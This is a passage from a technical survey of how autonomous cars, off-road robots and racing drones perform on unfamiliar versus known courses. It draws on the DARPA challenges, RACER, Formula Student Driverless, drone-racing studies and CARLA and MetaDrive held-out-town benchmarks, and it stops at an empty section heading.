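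None of this helped anyone win. In the qualifying week, 8 of 21 vehicles completed a 1.4-mile course with fixed and moving obstacles at a speedway in Fontana, California. DARPA let 15 teams through, of which two withdrew before the race on 13 March. Four more vehicles failed in or just outside the start area, one of them because its brakes locked and another because it circled the wrong way. The other nine got this far:

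| Mile | Team | What stopped the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | Red Team (Carnegie Mellon) | Left the course on mountain switchbacks and caught on a bank of earth |
| 6.7 | SciAutonics II | Stuck in an embankment |
| 6.0 | Digital Auto Drive | Stuck behind a football-sized rock after an official pause |
| 5.2 | Golem Group | Too little throttle for a steep hill |
| 1.3 | Caltech | Went through a fence and could not get back |
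| 1.2 | TerraMax | Backed away from bushes several times, then could not go on |
| 0.75 | SciAutonics I | Left the route and could not find it again |
| 0.45 | CIMAR | Tangled in wire |
| 0.2 | ENSCO | Flipped over at its first right-angle turn |

The longer distance alone could explain the fall from eight successes to none, since the race was about a hundred times as long as the qualifying course. If all vehicles were alike and had the same chance of completing every mile, 8 successes in 21 over 1.4 miles would put that chance at about 50%. At that rate, a vehicle would have effectively no chance of completing 142 miles, even if every mile were on the speedway. A far better vehicle, with a 99% chance per mile, would still finish only 24% of the time.

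Comparing equal distances removes most of the fall. Of the 13 vehicles that came to the start, four (31%) passed mile 1.4, against 38% on the qualifying course. With so few vehicles, that difference could easily be due to chance. The conditions also differed. The speedway had no mountain switchbacks, the teams had several days and a practice area there, and the weakest entrants had dropped out by the time of the race. Only some of the causes in the table suggest that unfamiliarity was the problem. Bushes and wire are hazards a robot might meet unexpectedly on an unfamiliar course, but a vehicle without enough throttle for a steep hill would have stopped on a familiar one too.

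### The Grand Challenge of 2005

DARPA held a second race on 8 October 2005, with the same two-hour rule and a prize of $2 million. It had told teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could cover the whole course, so a failure this time was more likely to come from the software than from the vehicle. Of the 23 vehicles that started, five finished the course of about 132 miles, four of them within the ten-hour limit. By the same rough calculation as before, a vehicle had a nearly 99% chance of completing each mile.

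Familiarity with the course may have helped vehicles in the qualifying rounds. Thrun and colleagues report that 11 of the 43 semifinalists completed the qualifying course on their first run, 13 on their second, 18 on their third and 21 on their fourth. The success rate rose from 26% to 49% over the four runs. Repairs between runs probably account for some of the improvement. Still, a tester who saw only the fourth run would have rated these vehicles much higher than one who saw only the first.

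The race file contained 2,935 points, on average about 72 metres apart, with a corridor between 3 and 30 metres wide, so no vehicle had to work out which way to go. The race mainly tested whether vehicles could find the road between the points at high speed and avoid obstacles. This is an easier problem than LAGR's, where the waypoints were far apart and the robots had to find their own way between them.

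Two of the leading teams used the two hours in opposite ways. Members of Carnegie Mellon's team edited the route by hand, turning DARPA's points into a more detailed path with "pace notes" like those a rally co-driver reads out to warn the driver about the next stretch. In rehearsals, the team allowed itself 1 hour and 45 minutes to produce the path file, which left 15 minutes for everything else. Its two robots still had to detect obstacles themselves, but people had thought about every part of the course before the robots reached it.

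On the morning of the race, a program on a Stanford laptop took about 20 seconds to smooth DARPA's path and calculate safe speeds for the bends. Stanley, Stanford's car, received the result and no other information about the course. The team had frozen the software well before the race, so Stanley could adjust to unfamiliar ground only with methods already on board.

### How Stanley learned

Stanley's lasers scanned the ground up to 30 metres ahead. The software divided the ground into cells and compared the heights of points within or near each cell. If two points differed by more than 15 cm, the cell counted as an obstacle. This rule worked badly because the car's bouncing caused errors in its estimated tilt. An error of half a degree shifts a point 30 metres away by about 26 cm, so flat road could count as an obstacle. On the team's reference data, the rule marked 12.6% of drivable ground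 as obstacle.

The two misleading points usually came from scans taken at different times, between which the tilt error had drifted. Stanford's engineers therefore modelled the height error as a random quantity whose variance grows in proportion to the time between the scans. A cell became an obstacle only if

P(|Zᵢ − Zⱼ| > δ) > α,

where Zᵢ and Zⱼ are the two measured heights, δ is the height threshold and α is a level of confidence such as 0.05. Two points from the same instant could then reveal a small rock, while two points taken further apart in time had to differ by much more.

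A search program set δ, α and the error model using data from human driving. A person drove only over clear ground, and the software labelled the strip under the car as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacle. The program then adjusted one setting at a time to fit these labels better. Many of the labels were wrong, because the ground beside a desert road is often flat and empty, but they were good enough for tuning. On independent test data, the share of drivable ground marked as obstacle fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. The share of the roadside marked as obstacle barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%, so the improvement did not come from marking fewer obstacles everywhere.

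Stanley learned here mostly how its own sensors go wrong, and a tilt error behaves much the same on an unfamiliar road. This is probably why the settings held up on an unknown course. But a road's appearance changes with surface, light and dust on the lens, so no set of training pictures could be relied on to cover the conditions on the course.

For appearance, Stanley learned while driving. The lasers could detect obstacles up to about 22 metres away, which was enough for 25 mph, but the team thought it would need 35 mph. A camera could see further but had no way of knowing which pixels were road. The software solved this by repeating a short cycle:

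1. It took a patch of ground 10 to 20 metres ahead that the lasers had found to be clear.
2. It located the same patch in the camera image and summarised its colours as a few clusters, each with an average colour and a spread.
3. If a new cluster resembled one in memory, it blended the two, which let the model follow gradual changes in light. If it resembled none, the software stored it as a new colour of road and, if the memory was full, dropped the cluster with the least support.
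4. It then marked pixels further away as drivable if they matched the colours in memory and connected to the patch.

When Stanley drove from pavement onto grass during qualifying, the model adapted in under a second. It was less reliable at longer distances. In tests on the 2004 course, it recognised about 90% of drivable ground on flat desert roads at 10 to 20 metres and 69% beyond 50 metres. On mountain roads, the figures were 88% and 55%. The team therefore never used the camera for steering. If the camera found no clear corridor within 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 mph and relied on its lasers.

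### What decided the race

For 68.2% of the 2005 course, limits calculated from the route file before the start set Stanley's speed. For the remaining 31.8%, the car slowed because of something it measured on the way, mostly rough or steep ground. A car that only followed the file's coordinates would probably have failed at Beer Bottle Pass, the hardest stretch, where a bank of earth reached well into DARPA's corridor. Stanley drove on average 66 cm to the right of the centre line there, and Thrun and colleagues suspect that driving 66 cm further left would have been fatal in many places.

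Stanley finished in 6 hours and 54 minutes, and Carnegie Mellon's robots came second and third, the faster one about 11 minutes later. Thrun and colleagues estimate that Stanley would have needed about 7 hours and 5 minutes without the camera, so the colour model saved roughly as much time as the margin of victory. The small gap after seven hours of driving suggests that careful human preparation and quick adaptation can produce nearly the same result. It does not show that learning on the move is the better strategy in general, because the teams had different vehicles, one of Carnegie Mellon's had engine trouble, and everybody drove the same single course.

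Stanford had also prepared for this kind of place by testing its robot, Stanley, on the 2004 course, which ended at the Nevada town where the 2005 race began, and in the Sonoran Desert in Arizona. Stanley drove its last 418 miles before qualifying without a failure, but 200 of those miles were laps of a test loop and so gave little evidence of how it would handle new roads. During the race, its laser data stalled 17 times, which put phantom obstacles in its map and caused four significant swerves, one of them onto a bank of earth that happened to be drivable. The only moving traffic on the course was other robots, and officials paused slower ones so that faster ones could pass. Stanley would not have been able to distinguish tall grass from rocks.

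### The Urban Challenge of 2007

DARPA's third race, on 3 November 2007, took place on the streets of a closed air base in Victorville, California. DARPA released the course information in two parts, rather than all at once as in 2005. At least a day before the final, teams received a file describing the road network, including lanes, junctions, stop signs and parking areas. They received the mission, a list of checkpoints to visit in order, only five minutes before the start.

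Five minutes was too short for a team of people to edit a path, so each vehicle had to plan its own route through the network. A day was long enough to study the network, however, and the qualifying rounds had taken place on the same base. The final therefore tested unknown routes in a known place. The unknowns were mostly the actions of other vehicles, since the robots shared the streets with one another and with human drivers. Blocked roads could also force a vehicle to replan, and the network file described bends only by scattered points. Six of the 11 finalists finished. Their success was early evidence that a robot could deal with live traffic on mapped streets, the conditions in which robotaxis also operate, but it provided little evidence about driving on unmapped streets.

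### RACER

DARPA returned to unmapped ground with RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency). DARPA (2020) announced it as a four-year programme of repeated field tests on varied terrain, with vehicles that DARPA would supply. As in LAGR, supplying the vehicles kept hardware differences out of the comparison, but RACER used off-road vehicles weighing about two tons.

The planned rules closed several loopholes from the earlier trials. Teams would get coordinates for the course boundaries, the waypoints and the goal, plus a coarse 1:50,000 map. Satellite positions would be accurate only to within about ten metres and not always available, so a vehicle could not follow a list of coordinates through a narrow gap. The rules also banned maps from previous runs, so a vehicle could not simply repeat its first run. DARPA's targets for the first phase were an average speed of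 18 km/h and no more than one intervention every 2 km. For the second phase they were 29 km/h and one every 10 km, on courses of 15 to 30 km or more.

The first experiment took place in spring 2022 on six desert courses at Fort Irwin, California. According to DARPA's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022), three teams made more than 40 runs of about two miles each and reached just under 20 mph. The vehicles' main difficulty was telling harmless obstacles from dangerous ones at speed. The second experiment was set in the steeper hills of Camp Roberts, also in California.

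The third test, in March 2023, was again held at Fort Irwin, this time with nobody in the vehicles. DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) reports more than 55 runs of roughly four to 11 miles and speeds of about 25 mph. The vehicles covered a total of 246 miles in 24.6 hours on the course, an average of 10 mph (16 km/h). That is a little below the first-phase target, although the hours may include stops.

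The fourth experiment, in late 2023, was the best test on unseen ground. It took place on military land in Texas, among trees, thick vegetation, hidden ditches and creek crossings. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) states that the two remaining teams had never operated there, had seen no sensor data from the area and had no practice before the official runs. They completed more than 30 runs of 3 to 10 miles, over 150 miles in total, at up to 30 mph, and did equally well at night.

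The desert experience thus carried over to a quite different landscape, which the Grand Challenges could not show. How well it carried over is less clear. DARPA's announcements of the third and fourth experiments give the number of completed runs and the top speeds but omit how many runs failed and how often people intervened, so the results cannot be compared with the targets. The teams could also improve their software on site during the Texas experiment, so the ground was no longer entirely new in the later runs. All the runs were within 15 square miles, which makes them closer to repeated trials in one place than to trials in 30 separate places.

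*RoadRunner* (2024) describes X-Racer, a system that drives an off-road buggy at up to 15 m/s (34 mph) towards a series of goals without satellite positioning or a precise prior map. A neural network sorts camera images into classes such as trail, vegetation and rock, and the planner combines these with laser measurements to estimate where the vehicle can drive. The network learns the classes from training images, so it can misclassify an unfamiliar plant or surface.

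DARPA held RACER's eighth and last experiment at Fort Irwin, where the programme had begun. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (January 2026) names a cut in the time needed to retrain a model for new terrain, from weeks to a day, as a major achievement. This is useful to an army, but it also means that even if a course were kept secret until the day before a test, a team with data from the area could still train its system on it.

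The army had meanwhile begun to use the vehicles in exercises. In October 2025, engineers at Fort Hood in Texas paired a 12-ton tracked RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched charge for clearing minefields. In November, a cavalry regiment sent the smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance in a mock battle at Fort Irwin. Work continued after the announced end. OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* reports that four RACER vehicles searched for targets together at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026, and that a further test with soldiers would follow in December. An operator used satellite imagery to mark a passable corridor, and a person had to approve the simulated rocket strike. According to Digi24's *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS*, the vehicles built their own maps as they drove, without satellite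 positioning. These were demonstrations of military tasks, and one successful mission before invited guests is much weaker evidence of how the vehicles handle unfamiliar ground than the 30 runs in Texas.

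## Races on known and unknown tracks

Racing can be used to measure how much knowing a course helps, because a team can time the same vehicle on the same track with and without a map. Formula Student Driverless, in which university teams race cars they built themselves, comes close to a regular experiment of this kind. Formula Student Germany held the first driverless competition in 2017. Cars drive one at a time around a closed loop of up to 500 metres, marked out with small cones. Under the original rules, a car had to complete ten laps of a track it had never driven.

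### From cones to a map

A team from ETH Zurich won the German event in 2017 and 2018. Kabzan and colleagues describe how its car learned a track:

1. It detected the cones. The software removed the ground from each laser scan, grouped the remaining points, and kept a group if it had about as many points as a cone would at that distance. A yellow cone has a black stripe and a blue one a white stripe, so a small neural network could tell them apart by how strongly each part reflected the laser. Cameras detected the cones independently, in case the laser scanner failed.
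2. It worked out where the track went. The software joined the cones into triangles and listed possible paths through the midpoints of their sides. It rejected paths with sharp kinks, uneven width, irregularly spaced cones or cones of the wrong colour, and repeated this every 50 milliseconds.
3. It built a map while driving at about 3 m/s. The software kept many guesses about the positions of the car and the cones, and favoured those that best matched new measurements.
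4. It recognised the closed loop. The lap was complete when the guesses agreed closely, all of them put the car near the start, and the car faced roughly the same way as when it set off.
5. It raced. The software froze the map and planned two seconds ahead, which took in bends the sensors could not yet detect. The car cut corners as a human driver would and reached a sideways acceleration of 1.5 g, close to the limit of its tyres.

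The second step depends on cones on the same side being at most five metres apart, as the rule book requires. When the team tried wider gaps, the car predicted the track less accurately. On the competition track, 4.2% of the planned paths left the real track, but only at points more than seven metres ahead, which gave the car over two seconds to correct them at 3 m/s.

The 2018 results do not show how much time the map saved. All ten recorded laps took between 28.5 and 28.9 seconds. The first was only 0.3 seconds slower than the second, so it cannot have been a slow mapping lap.

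### A separate event for the unknown lap

The ten-lap format gave teams little reason to drive fast on an unknown track. Suppose a car takes 90 seconds for its first lap and 30 seconds for each of the other nine, or six minutes in total. Doubling its first-lap speed would save 45 seconds, or 12.5% of the total. In a one-lap event, the same improvement would halve the car's time.

After the 2018 season, the organisers therefore split the competition. Autocross became a single lap of an unknown track, and Trackdrive became ten laps of the same course, for which a car could use the map from its Autocross run. Formula Student Germany's *Formula Student Rules 2026* still list the two as separate disciplines. *Accurate Mapping and Planning for Autonomous Racing* (Andresen, Brandemuehl and colleagues, 2020) describes the Zurich team's response, a 2019 car that raised the top speed on unknown tracks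 from 3 to 12 m/s and won the German event overall.

To drive faster, the car had to recognise the track from further away. The earlier software classified a cone's colour from laser reflections alone, and at 12.5 to 15 metres it was right 80% of the time. The new software located the cone with the laser, then identified its colour from the matching patch of a camera image. Its accuracy at the same distance rounded to 100%, although both networks had been trained only on cones within ten metres.

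The planner needed distant cones, but their measured positions were too uncertain for an accurate map, so the team kept two maps. The planner chose a path using a temporary map that included distant cones. The permanent map, for use in Trackdrive, included a cone only once the car had come close to it.

At 2.8 m/s, the old software placed cones with a typical error of 0.20 metres. The new software reduced this to 0.16 metres on the same recorded data, so the improvement in mapping at low speed came from the software. At 12 m/s, the error was 0.29 metres. The cause of the fourfold increase in speed is less clear, because the team had also built a new car with better sensors. The speed of 12 m/s was still a compromise, because the software planned at most 15 metres ahead, which is 1.25 seconds of driving at that speed and well short of Kabzan and colleagues' two seconds.

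### Learning the grip as well as the shape

Even when a track's layout is known, an autonomous car's software still has to determine how fast the car can take each bend. Engineers can measure the grip on a permanent circuit beforehand, but Formula Student tracks are temporary and often on asphalt that the teams don't know. *Pushing the Performance Limits in Autonomous Racing* (Bergerhoff, Baader and colleagues, 2026) presents software that learns the usable grip lap by lap. It records how stable the car was at each point on the track, and on the next lap it allows more speed where the car was stable and less where it slid or strayed from its path.

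Over ten laps of a test track, the software averaged 26.9 seconds per lap, compared with 29.3 seconds for a version with a fixed, cautious setting. Learning the grip cut the average lap time by about 8% on this track, though a less cautious fixed setting would have narrowed the difference.

The team then compared the car with a human driver who had never seen the track or driven the car. Their first laps took about the same time. The driver skidded early on after misjudging the grip, but he reached his best time by about the third lap. The car improved slowly and was still about three seconds behind on the last lap. The driver's second lap was most similar in speed to the car's eighth.

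The driver was new to this track but had experience of grip from other driving, whereas the car's software started from a cautious setting and had to learn the rest. The car also followed the centre of the track instead of a racing line, so part of the three seconds may be unrelated to learning. One driver is too few to tell how a typical human would do. Still, only the first lap was on unknown ground, and the car and driver had similar first laps, so the car did better on an unknown track than the final gap suggests.

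Results from a 2025 competition in Italy give a rough estimate of how much a car is slowed by not knowing a track's shape. One car took 51.2 seconds for its first lap and 41.6 for its second, and Bergerhoff and colleagues, whose team raced against it, attribute the difference to a first lap spent learning the course. If they are right, knowing the track cut that car's lap time by 19%. The standing start probably explains little of this, because another rival took 40.9 seconds for each of its first two laps. Bergerhoff and colleagues' own car took 27.3 seconds for its first lap and 24.5 for its best. Its slowest lap was far quicker than any lap by either rival, so differences between the cars affected lap times much more than knowledge of the track did.

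### What a full map saves

A simulator allows a more controlled comparison. Evans, Jordaan and Engelbrecht (2024), in *High-performance Racing on Unmapped Tracks using Local Maps*, simulated a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner on three walled tracks. One version of the car had a complete map of the track. The other built a new map from each scan, covering only the stretch of track it could detect. These maps averaged 11 metres in length and ranged from under 3 to 26 metres. Both versions used the same method to calculate a racing line and a speed for each point on it.

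Planning from only the visible track was slower than planning with a full map, by an average of 3.28% of the lap time without the map. The difference was 1.8%, 2.9% and 5.2% on the three tracks, and came mostly from bends, where the car slowed more because it could not detect what followed. The choice of planning method mattered about as much as the map. Compared with the planner that had no full map, a neural network that steered directly from the laser scan was 3.2% slower, and a simple program that steered towards the largest gap was 8.8% slower.

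This small loss may not carry over to roads with traffic. The simulated track had a wall on each side, so when the car could detect only one wall, it assumed that the other ran parallel at a standard distance. That assumption would fail at a junction. The track also had no moving objects. On a real road, a bend may hide a cyclist or a broken-down lorry that a prior map would not show, so a car has to slow down for safety even if it has a map. On blind bends, a map might therefore save even less time than it did in the simulator. Elsewhere it could be much more useful, because a road map also contains traffic rules. A car without them may drive through a junction where it should stop, an error that would not lengthen its trip. Evans and colleagues also averaged only completed laps, so any extra crashes from driving without a map would not show up in their lap times.

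### Drones on unseen tracks

Drone racing shows more clearly what happens when software trained on one track has to race on another. A racing drone flies through a series of gates in a set order, and reinforcement learning can train its software in a simulator within hours. In 2023, a drone trained this way beat human champions, but Wang, Xing and colleagues (2024) point out in *Environment as Policy* that such systems won on a track they knew and needed complete retraining for any other.

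In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) investigated why drone-racing policies fail on tracks they were not trained on. They trained a policy on a figure-of-eight track and then added a gate directly on its usual path. The drone could fly through the new gate without changing course, but it crashed after doing so. Another policy turned the wrong way at the first gate of an unfamiliar track because its training track had required that turn.

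Both policies received the positions of the next two gates at every moment, and neither contained a recorded path like the one Apollo 1.0 replays. They therefore had the information they needed to fly a new track. During training, however, a single sequence of movements always worked, so the policies did not have to learn to use that information properly. A vehicle that receives live measurements of its surroundings may therefore still not rely on them to drive.

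Training on many tracks can prepare a racing policy for unknown ones, but early in training the policy learns little from a track that is far too hard. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to design the tracks. This design policy began with a plain oval of eight gates and repeatedly moved the gates in 100 simulated copies. It earned the highest reward for tracks of medium difficulty, where the drone passed some gates but not all. The resulting racing policy completed all six unseen test tracks in simulation, while policies trained with two simpler ways of varying the tracks completed two each. It could also fly a figure of eight while two gates moved sideways at 0.6 m/s, which had never happened in training. At 0.75 m/s, its success rate fell to 31%.

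The team then flew a real drone for nine laps on each of the six tracks, and all 54 laps succeeded. Because there were only six tracks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for new tracks is 39%, and even that assumes the team chose the six at random. External cameras measured the drone's position, so the flights tested control and planning but not perception.

Green and colleagues trained a policy on 96 varied tracks at once. Their generator drew a smooth closed curve and placed gates along it, so that every track was flyable. When the drone stopped improving on a track, the software was likely to replace that track with a new one. They tested the policy in simulation on 40 unseen tracks, with 25 runs on each from slightly different starting points. It succeeded in 69.8% of runs, compared with 2.4% for Wang and colleagues' method and none for policies trained on a single track.

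The difference between 2.4% here and a perfect record on six tracks shows how much a success rate depends on the choice of test tracks. Green and colleagues' choice may have favoured their own policy, because 31 of the 40 tracks came from the generator that had produced its training tracks. The layouts of those 31 were new but in-distribution. People designed the other nine, and the overall figure does not separate the two groups.

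On four of the human-designed tracks, a real drone flew six laps each without a crash, again with external cameras. This is compatible with the weaker simulated result, because a policy that fails on 30% of tracks still has a 24% chance of completing four randomly chosen ones. A version that steered by simulated camera images succeeded in 60.8% of runs on the 40 tracks, but the images showed the next gate brighter than the rest, which a real camera would not do.

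The policy had to give up some speed to fly tracks it had not trained on. The table shows simulated lap times in seconds from Green and colleagues' study:

| Track | Policy trained on that track | Green and colleagues' general policy | Wang and colleagues' general policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 8 | 2.55 | 2.94 | 4.75 |
| Big S | 4.10 | 4.51 | 7.51 |
| Kidney | 2.34 | 3.20 | 4.94 |
| Split S | 4.70 | 5.14 | crashed |

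Green and colleagues' general policy took between 9% and 37% longer than the track-specific policies, with an average of 18%. They report the loss as 14.52% because they divide the difference by the general policy's time.

Wang and colleagues had found a smaller loss of speed on some tracks. Their general policy ranged from 37% slower to 19% faster than their own track-specific policies. But a general policy should not beat a well-trained specialist on the specialist's own track. Theirs did on Big S, where their specialist took 9.2 seconds, more than twice as long as Green and colleagues' specialist. The loss appeared small there because the specialist was slow. Wang and colleagues' general policy took 83% to 111% longer than the faster specialists in the table on the three tracks it completed, partly because it flew with limited thrust.

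Training on many tracks was also good preparation for racing on one. When Green and colleagues trained their general policy further on a single track, it matched or beat the specialist's lap time after about 23% of the training rounds the specialist had needed.

Some studies use "unseen" more loosely. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated drone passed 26 of 30 gates in held-out tasks. These tasks used new combinations of tracks and gate sizes that had all appeared in training. The result shows that the policy could combine two things it had learned separately, but it doesn't measure performance on a new track.

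### What a fixed track tests well

Full-size driverless racing mostly takes place on known tracks. The Indy Autonomous Challenge and the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League run cars of a common design on permanent circuits. Teams can map these circuits beforehand, as the Munich team did in Abu Dhabi. These races are therefore poor evidence of how a car would drive on unfamiliar roads, though a fixed track is the better test for other questions.

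Control at the limit of grip is easier to measure on a known track. On an unknown track, a slow lap could mean that the car detected a bend late, planned a poor line or handled badly. If every team has the same kind of car and a full map, late detection is largely ruled out. Repeated laps also make small differences measurable. A change that saves a tenth of a second would show up over 20 laps of one circuit, but not over single laps of 20 different ones.

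Delay is also easier to study in races. In Kabzan and colleagues' car, about 300 milliseconds passed between detecting a cone and sending the resulting command to the wheels. At 12 m/s, the car travels 3.6 metres in that time. The team therefore had to limit the car's speed and torque, which they gave as one reason it fell short of human performance.

A fixed track also helps to isolate the skill of overtaking. In *Strategizing at Speed*, Papuc, Peters and colleagues (2026) raced two drones against each other. Each drone was given the full track layout and its opponent's exact position and speed. One type of planner predicted the opponent's path and treated it as a moving obstacle. Another took longer because it calculated how the opponent would respond to each manoeuvre. The drone behind was responsible for avoiding a collision but could fly faster. The drone that spent more time in front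 won.

At moderate speeds, the planner that anticipated responses did better. At higher speeds it lost its advantage because the drones had moved before it finished calculating. Papuc and colleagues then trained a neural network to approximate its output quickly, and this version beat both other planners in simulation and in real flights. If the track had been unknown, a drone might have won because it found the next gate sooner, and the effect of calculation time would have been much harder to detect.

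Kabzan and colleagues argue that road vehicles also need control near the limit of grip, for emergency swerves and slippery surfaces. A closed circuit is a safe place to test this. But racing engineers can practise on the track and measure its grip in advance, while a road car that meets ice on an unfamiliar bend has to estimate the grip as it drives.

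## Simulation tests in held-out towns and on generated roads

In a simulator, researchers can change the town while keeping the weather, traffic and car exactly the same, which they cannot do on real roads. They train a driving system in some towns, freeze it, and test it in a held-out town, one not used for training or tuning. The drop in performance from familiar to unseen towns is the generalisation gap.

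Part of the gap may arise because the held-out town is harder for any driver. To check this, researchers could train a second system in the held-out town and test it in the first one. Both systems will do worse in the same town if that town is harder, but each will do worse in the town it wasn't trained in if unfamiliarity causes the gap. None of the studies below includes this swap, but two of them use the same pair of towns in opposite roles.

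### How to score a simulated drive

Much of this research uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving with a small set of hand-built towns. The simplest score is the success rate, the share of trips on which the car reaches its goal. Studies differ on whether a trip with a collision can count as a success. Another score, route completion, is the share of a route's length that the car drives.

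The CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems, combines progress and mistakes in one number. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the driving score on route i as

Rᵢ × Pᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the percentage of the route completed and Pᵢ is a penalty factor that shrinks with each infraction, such as a collision.

Suppose each infraction multiplies P by 0.7. A car finishes one route with one infraction and stops halfway along another with none. It scores 70 and 50, so its average driving score is 60, and its average route completion is 75%. Its success rate is 50%, or zero if the tester counts any trip with an infraction as a failure.

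Under a penalty of this kind, a car can score higher by stopping before the end of the route. If it commits one infraction in each fifth of the route, finishing earns 100 × 0.7⁵ = 16.8 points, while stopping after three fifths earns 60 × 0.7³ = 20.6. The organisers of the CARLA Leaderboard replaced the exponential penalty with a linear one to end the search for the best moment to stop.

### The first held-out town

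In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced a driving simulator with two towns. They trained three systems in Town 1, which had 2.9 km of road, and tested them in Town 2, which had 1.4 km and different buildings and textures. One system was a modular pipeline, one imitated about 14 hours of human driving, and one learned by trial and error over the equivalent of 12 days of driving. None had a detailed map, but a route planner gave each one directions at junctions.

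Training covered four kinds of weather, and the team held out two more. A trip succeeded if the car reached its goal in the time that the best route would take at 10 km/h, even if it hit something on the way. On trips among cars and pedestrians, the success rates were:

| System | Town 1, training weather | Town 1, new weather | Town 2, training weather | Town 2, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
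| Modular pipeline | 77% | 89% | 24% | 44% |
| Imitation | 83% | 82% | 38% | 42% |
| Trial and error | 7% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Even the trips in the first column had start and end points that did not occur in training. The imitation system completed 83% of new routes in the town where it trained and 38% in a new town. New weather made almost no difference to its results in Town 1. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that the systems performed better in new weather than in a new town because they trained in several kinds of weather but only one town.

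The modular pipeline's performance dropped even more in Town 2, although its planner used hand-written rules. Its perception network had learned to recognise roads from 2,500 images of the training environment. When the network could not detect the road in Town 2, the planner had no road to follow.

The success rates understate how much worse the systems drove in Town 2, because trips there averaged 360 metres, compared with 770 in Town 1, and collisions did not end a trip. Per kilometre, the imitation system hit fixed objects 13 times as often in Town 2 as in Town 1, and the modular pipeline hit them 23 times as often.

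### Counting collisions as failures

Two years later, an improved imitation system called CILRS almost closed the gap on the 2017 test, completing 92% of trips in familiar conditions and 90% in Town 2 with new weather. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CILRS, also proposed a stricter test called NoCrash. Any collision above a set force ends the trip as a failure, and each system drives the same routes with no traffic, regular traffic and dense traffic.

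The table gives success rates in Town 1 with training weather, followed by those in Town 2 with new weather:

| System | No traffic | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIL, the 2017 imitation method | 79% → 24% | 60% → 13% | 21% → 2% |
| CAL, which first estimates a few facts about the scene | 81% → 25% | 73% → 14% | 42% → 10% |
| MT, which also learns to label parts of the image | 84% → 57% | 54% → 32% | 13% → 14% |
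| CILR, imitation with a deeper network | 92% → 66% | 72% → 54% | 28% → 13% |
| CILRS, which also learns to predict its own speed | 97% → 90% | 83% → 56% | 42% → 24% |

With regular traffic, CILRS lost 27 percentage points on NoCrash, compared with 2 on the older test. The small gap on the older test also depended on the weather. In Town 2 with the training weather, CILRS completed only 66% of the older test's trips, 24 points less than when both the town and the weather were new. A study that reported only the combined condition would therefore have missed most of the gap. One would expect that condition to be the hardest, and Codevilla and colleagues do not explain why it wasn't.

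Training CILRS on 100 hours of driving in Town 1 instead of 10 hours raised its success rate with regular traffic from 83% to 87% in Town 1, but lowered it from 57% to 43% in Town 2 with new weather. On empty streets in Town 2 with new weather, the share of trips that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%.

Codevilla and colleagues trace many such failures to a shortcut. In the recordings, a stopped car usually stays stopped for the next moment, for example at a red light. The model therefore learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, and once stopped it may never start again. Ninety more hours of recordings on the same streets added many more of these moments but little variety.

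The extra data had a similar effect at traffic lights. On empty streets, the share of red lights that CILRS drove through fell from 47% to 27% in Town 1 but rose from 64% to 78% in Town 2 with new weather. In NoCrash, running a red light counts as a failure only if the car then hits something. The version with 10 hours of data could therefore complete 90% of its trips in this Town 2 test while running most of the red lights.

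The scores from 2017 and 2019 are now mainly of historical interest, since researchers have moved on to harder tests in more towns. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021), from the transition period, still used training data from Town 1 alone for NoCrash, but used a separate set of about 69 hours of driving for the new CARLA Leaderboard.

### Roads made by a program

A few hand-built towns are not enough to find out how many places a system needs to train in. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*, therefore wrote a simulator that can assemble any number of maps:

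1. It picks a type of road piece at random, such as a curve, a roundabout or a junction, and chooses random values for features such as lane width and curvature.
2. It joins the piece to an open end of the existing road network.
3. If the new piece crosses an existing road, the program discards it and tries another. After too many failures, it also removes the piece before.
4. It stops when the map has the required number of pieces.

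The team trained policies with two reinforcement-learning methods on different numbers of maps, then tested them on held-out maps from the same generator. Policies trained on one map did far better on that map than on new ones. With more training maps, policies succeeded more often on new maps and crashed or drove off the road much less often. With enough training maps, they performed as well on new maps as on the ones they had trained on.

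These policies received distances to nearby objects, as a laser scanner would measure them, and a series of checkpoints about 50 metres apart, but no camera images. Unfamiliar buildings or textures so cannot explain the poor results after training on one map. Like the racing drones trained on a single track, the policies overfitted despite having live measurements, meaning they learned habits that worked only on the training course.

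Li and colleagues also tested the same kind of policies on 100 scenes from Waymo's recorded driving data. On these real road layouts, training on more generated maps no longer improved success. When the team trained policies on 100 scenes in total, success on the real test scenes rose as the share of real training scenes increased from none to all.

The roads may not be the only reason. Cars on the generated maps reacted to the policy's car, while cars in the real scenes repeated their recorded movements and would not brake for it. A policy that learned to rely on other cars giving way could fail in the real scenes even on a familiar road layout. The experiment shows that more generated maps did not help with real scenes as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of the roads.

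Policies trained on more than 100 real scenes did slightly better on the test scenes than on their training scenes. Li and colleagues suggest this is because people had picked the test scenes carefully, while the training scenes included faulty recordings. A gap of zero between training and test performance can therefore mean that the test scenes were easier.

Some of the same researchers then tried to make the traffic more realistic. Feng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *TrafficGen*, argue that generated scenes do not reflect the complexity of real roads and traffic. Recordings of real traffic are often incomplete because the recording car loses sight of other vehicles. In Waymo's data, only 30% of the recorded paths last longer than ten seconds. Feng and colleagues trained a network on 50,000 Waymo scenes to place vehicles on a real map and give them longer paths. Training a driving policy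 in the resulting traffic improved its safety. However, the network needs an existing map, so it cannot create new places to drive.

### Held-out towns in 2026

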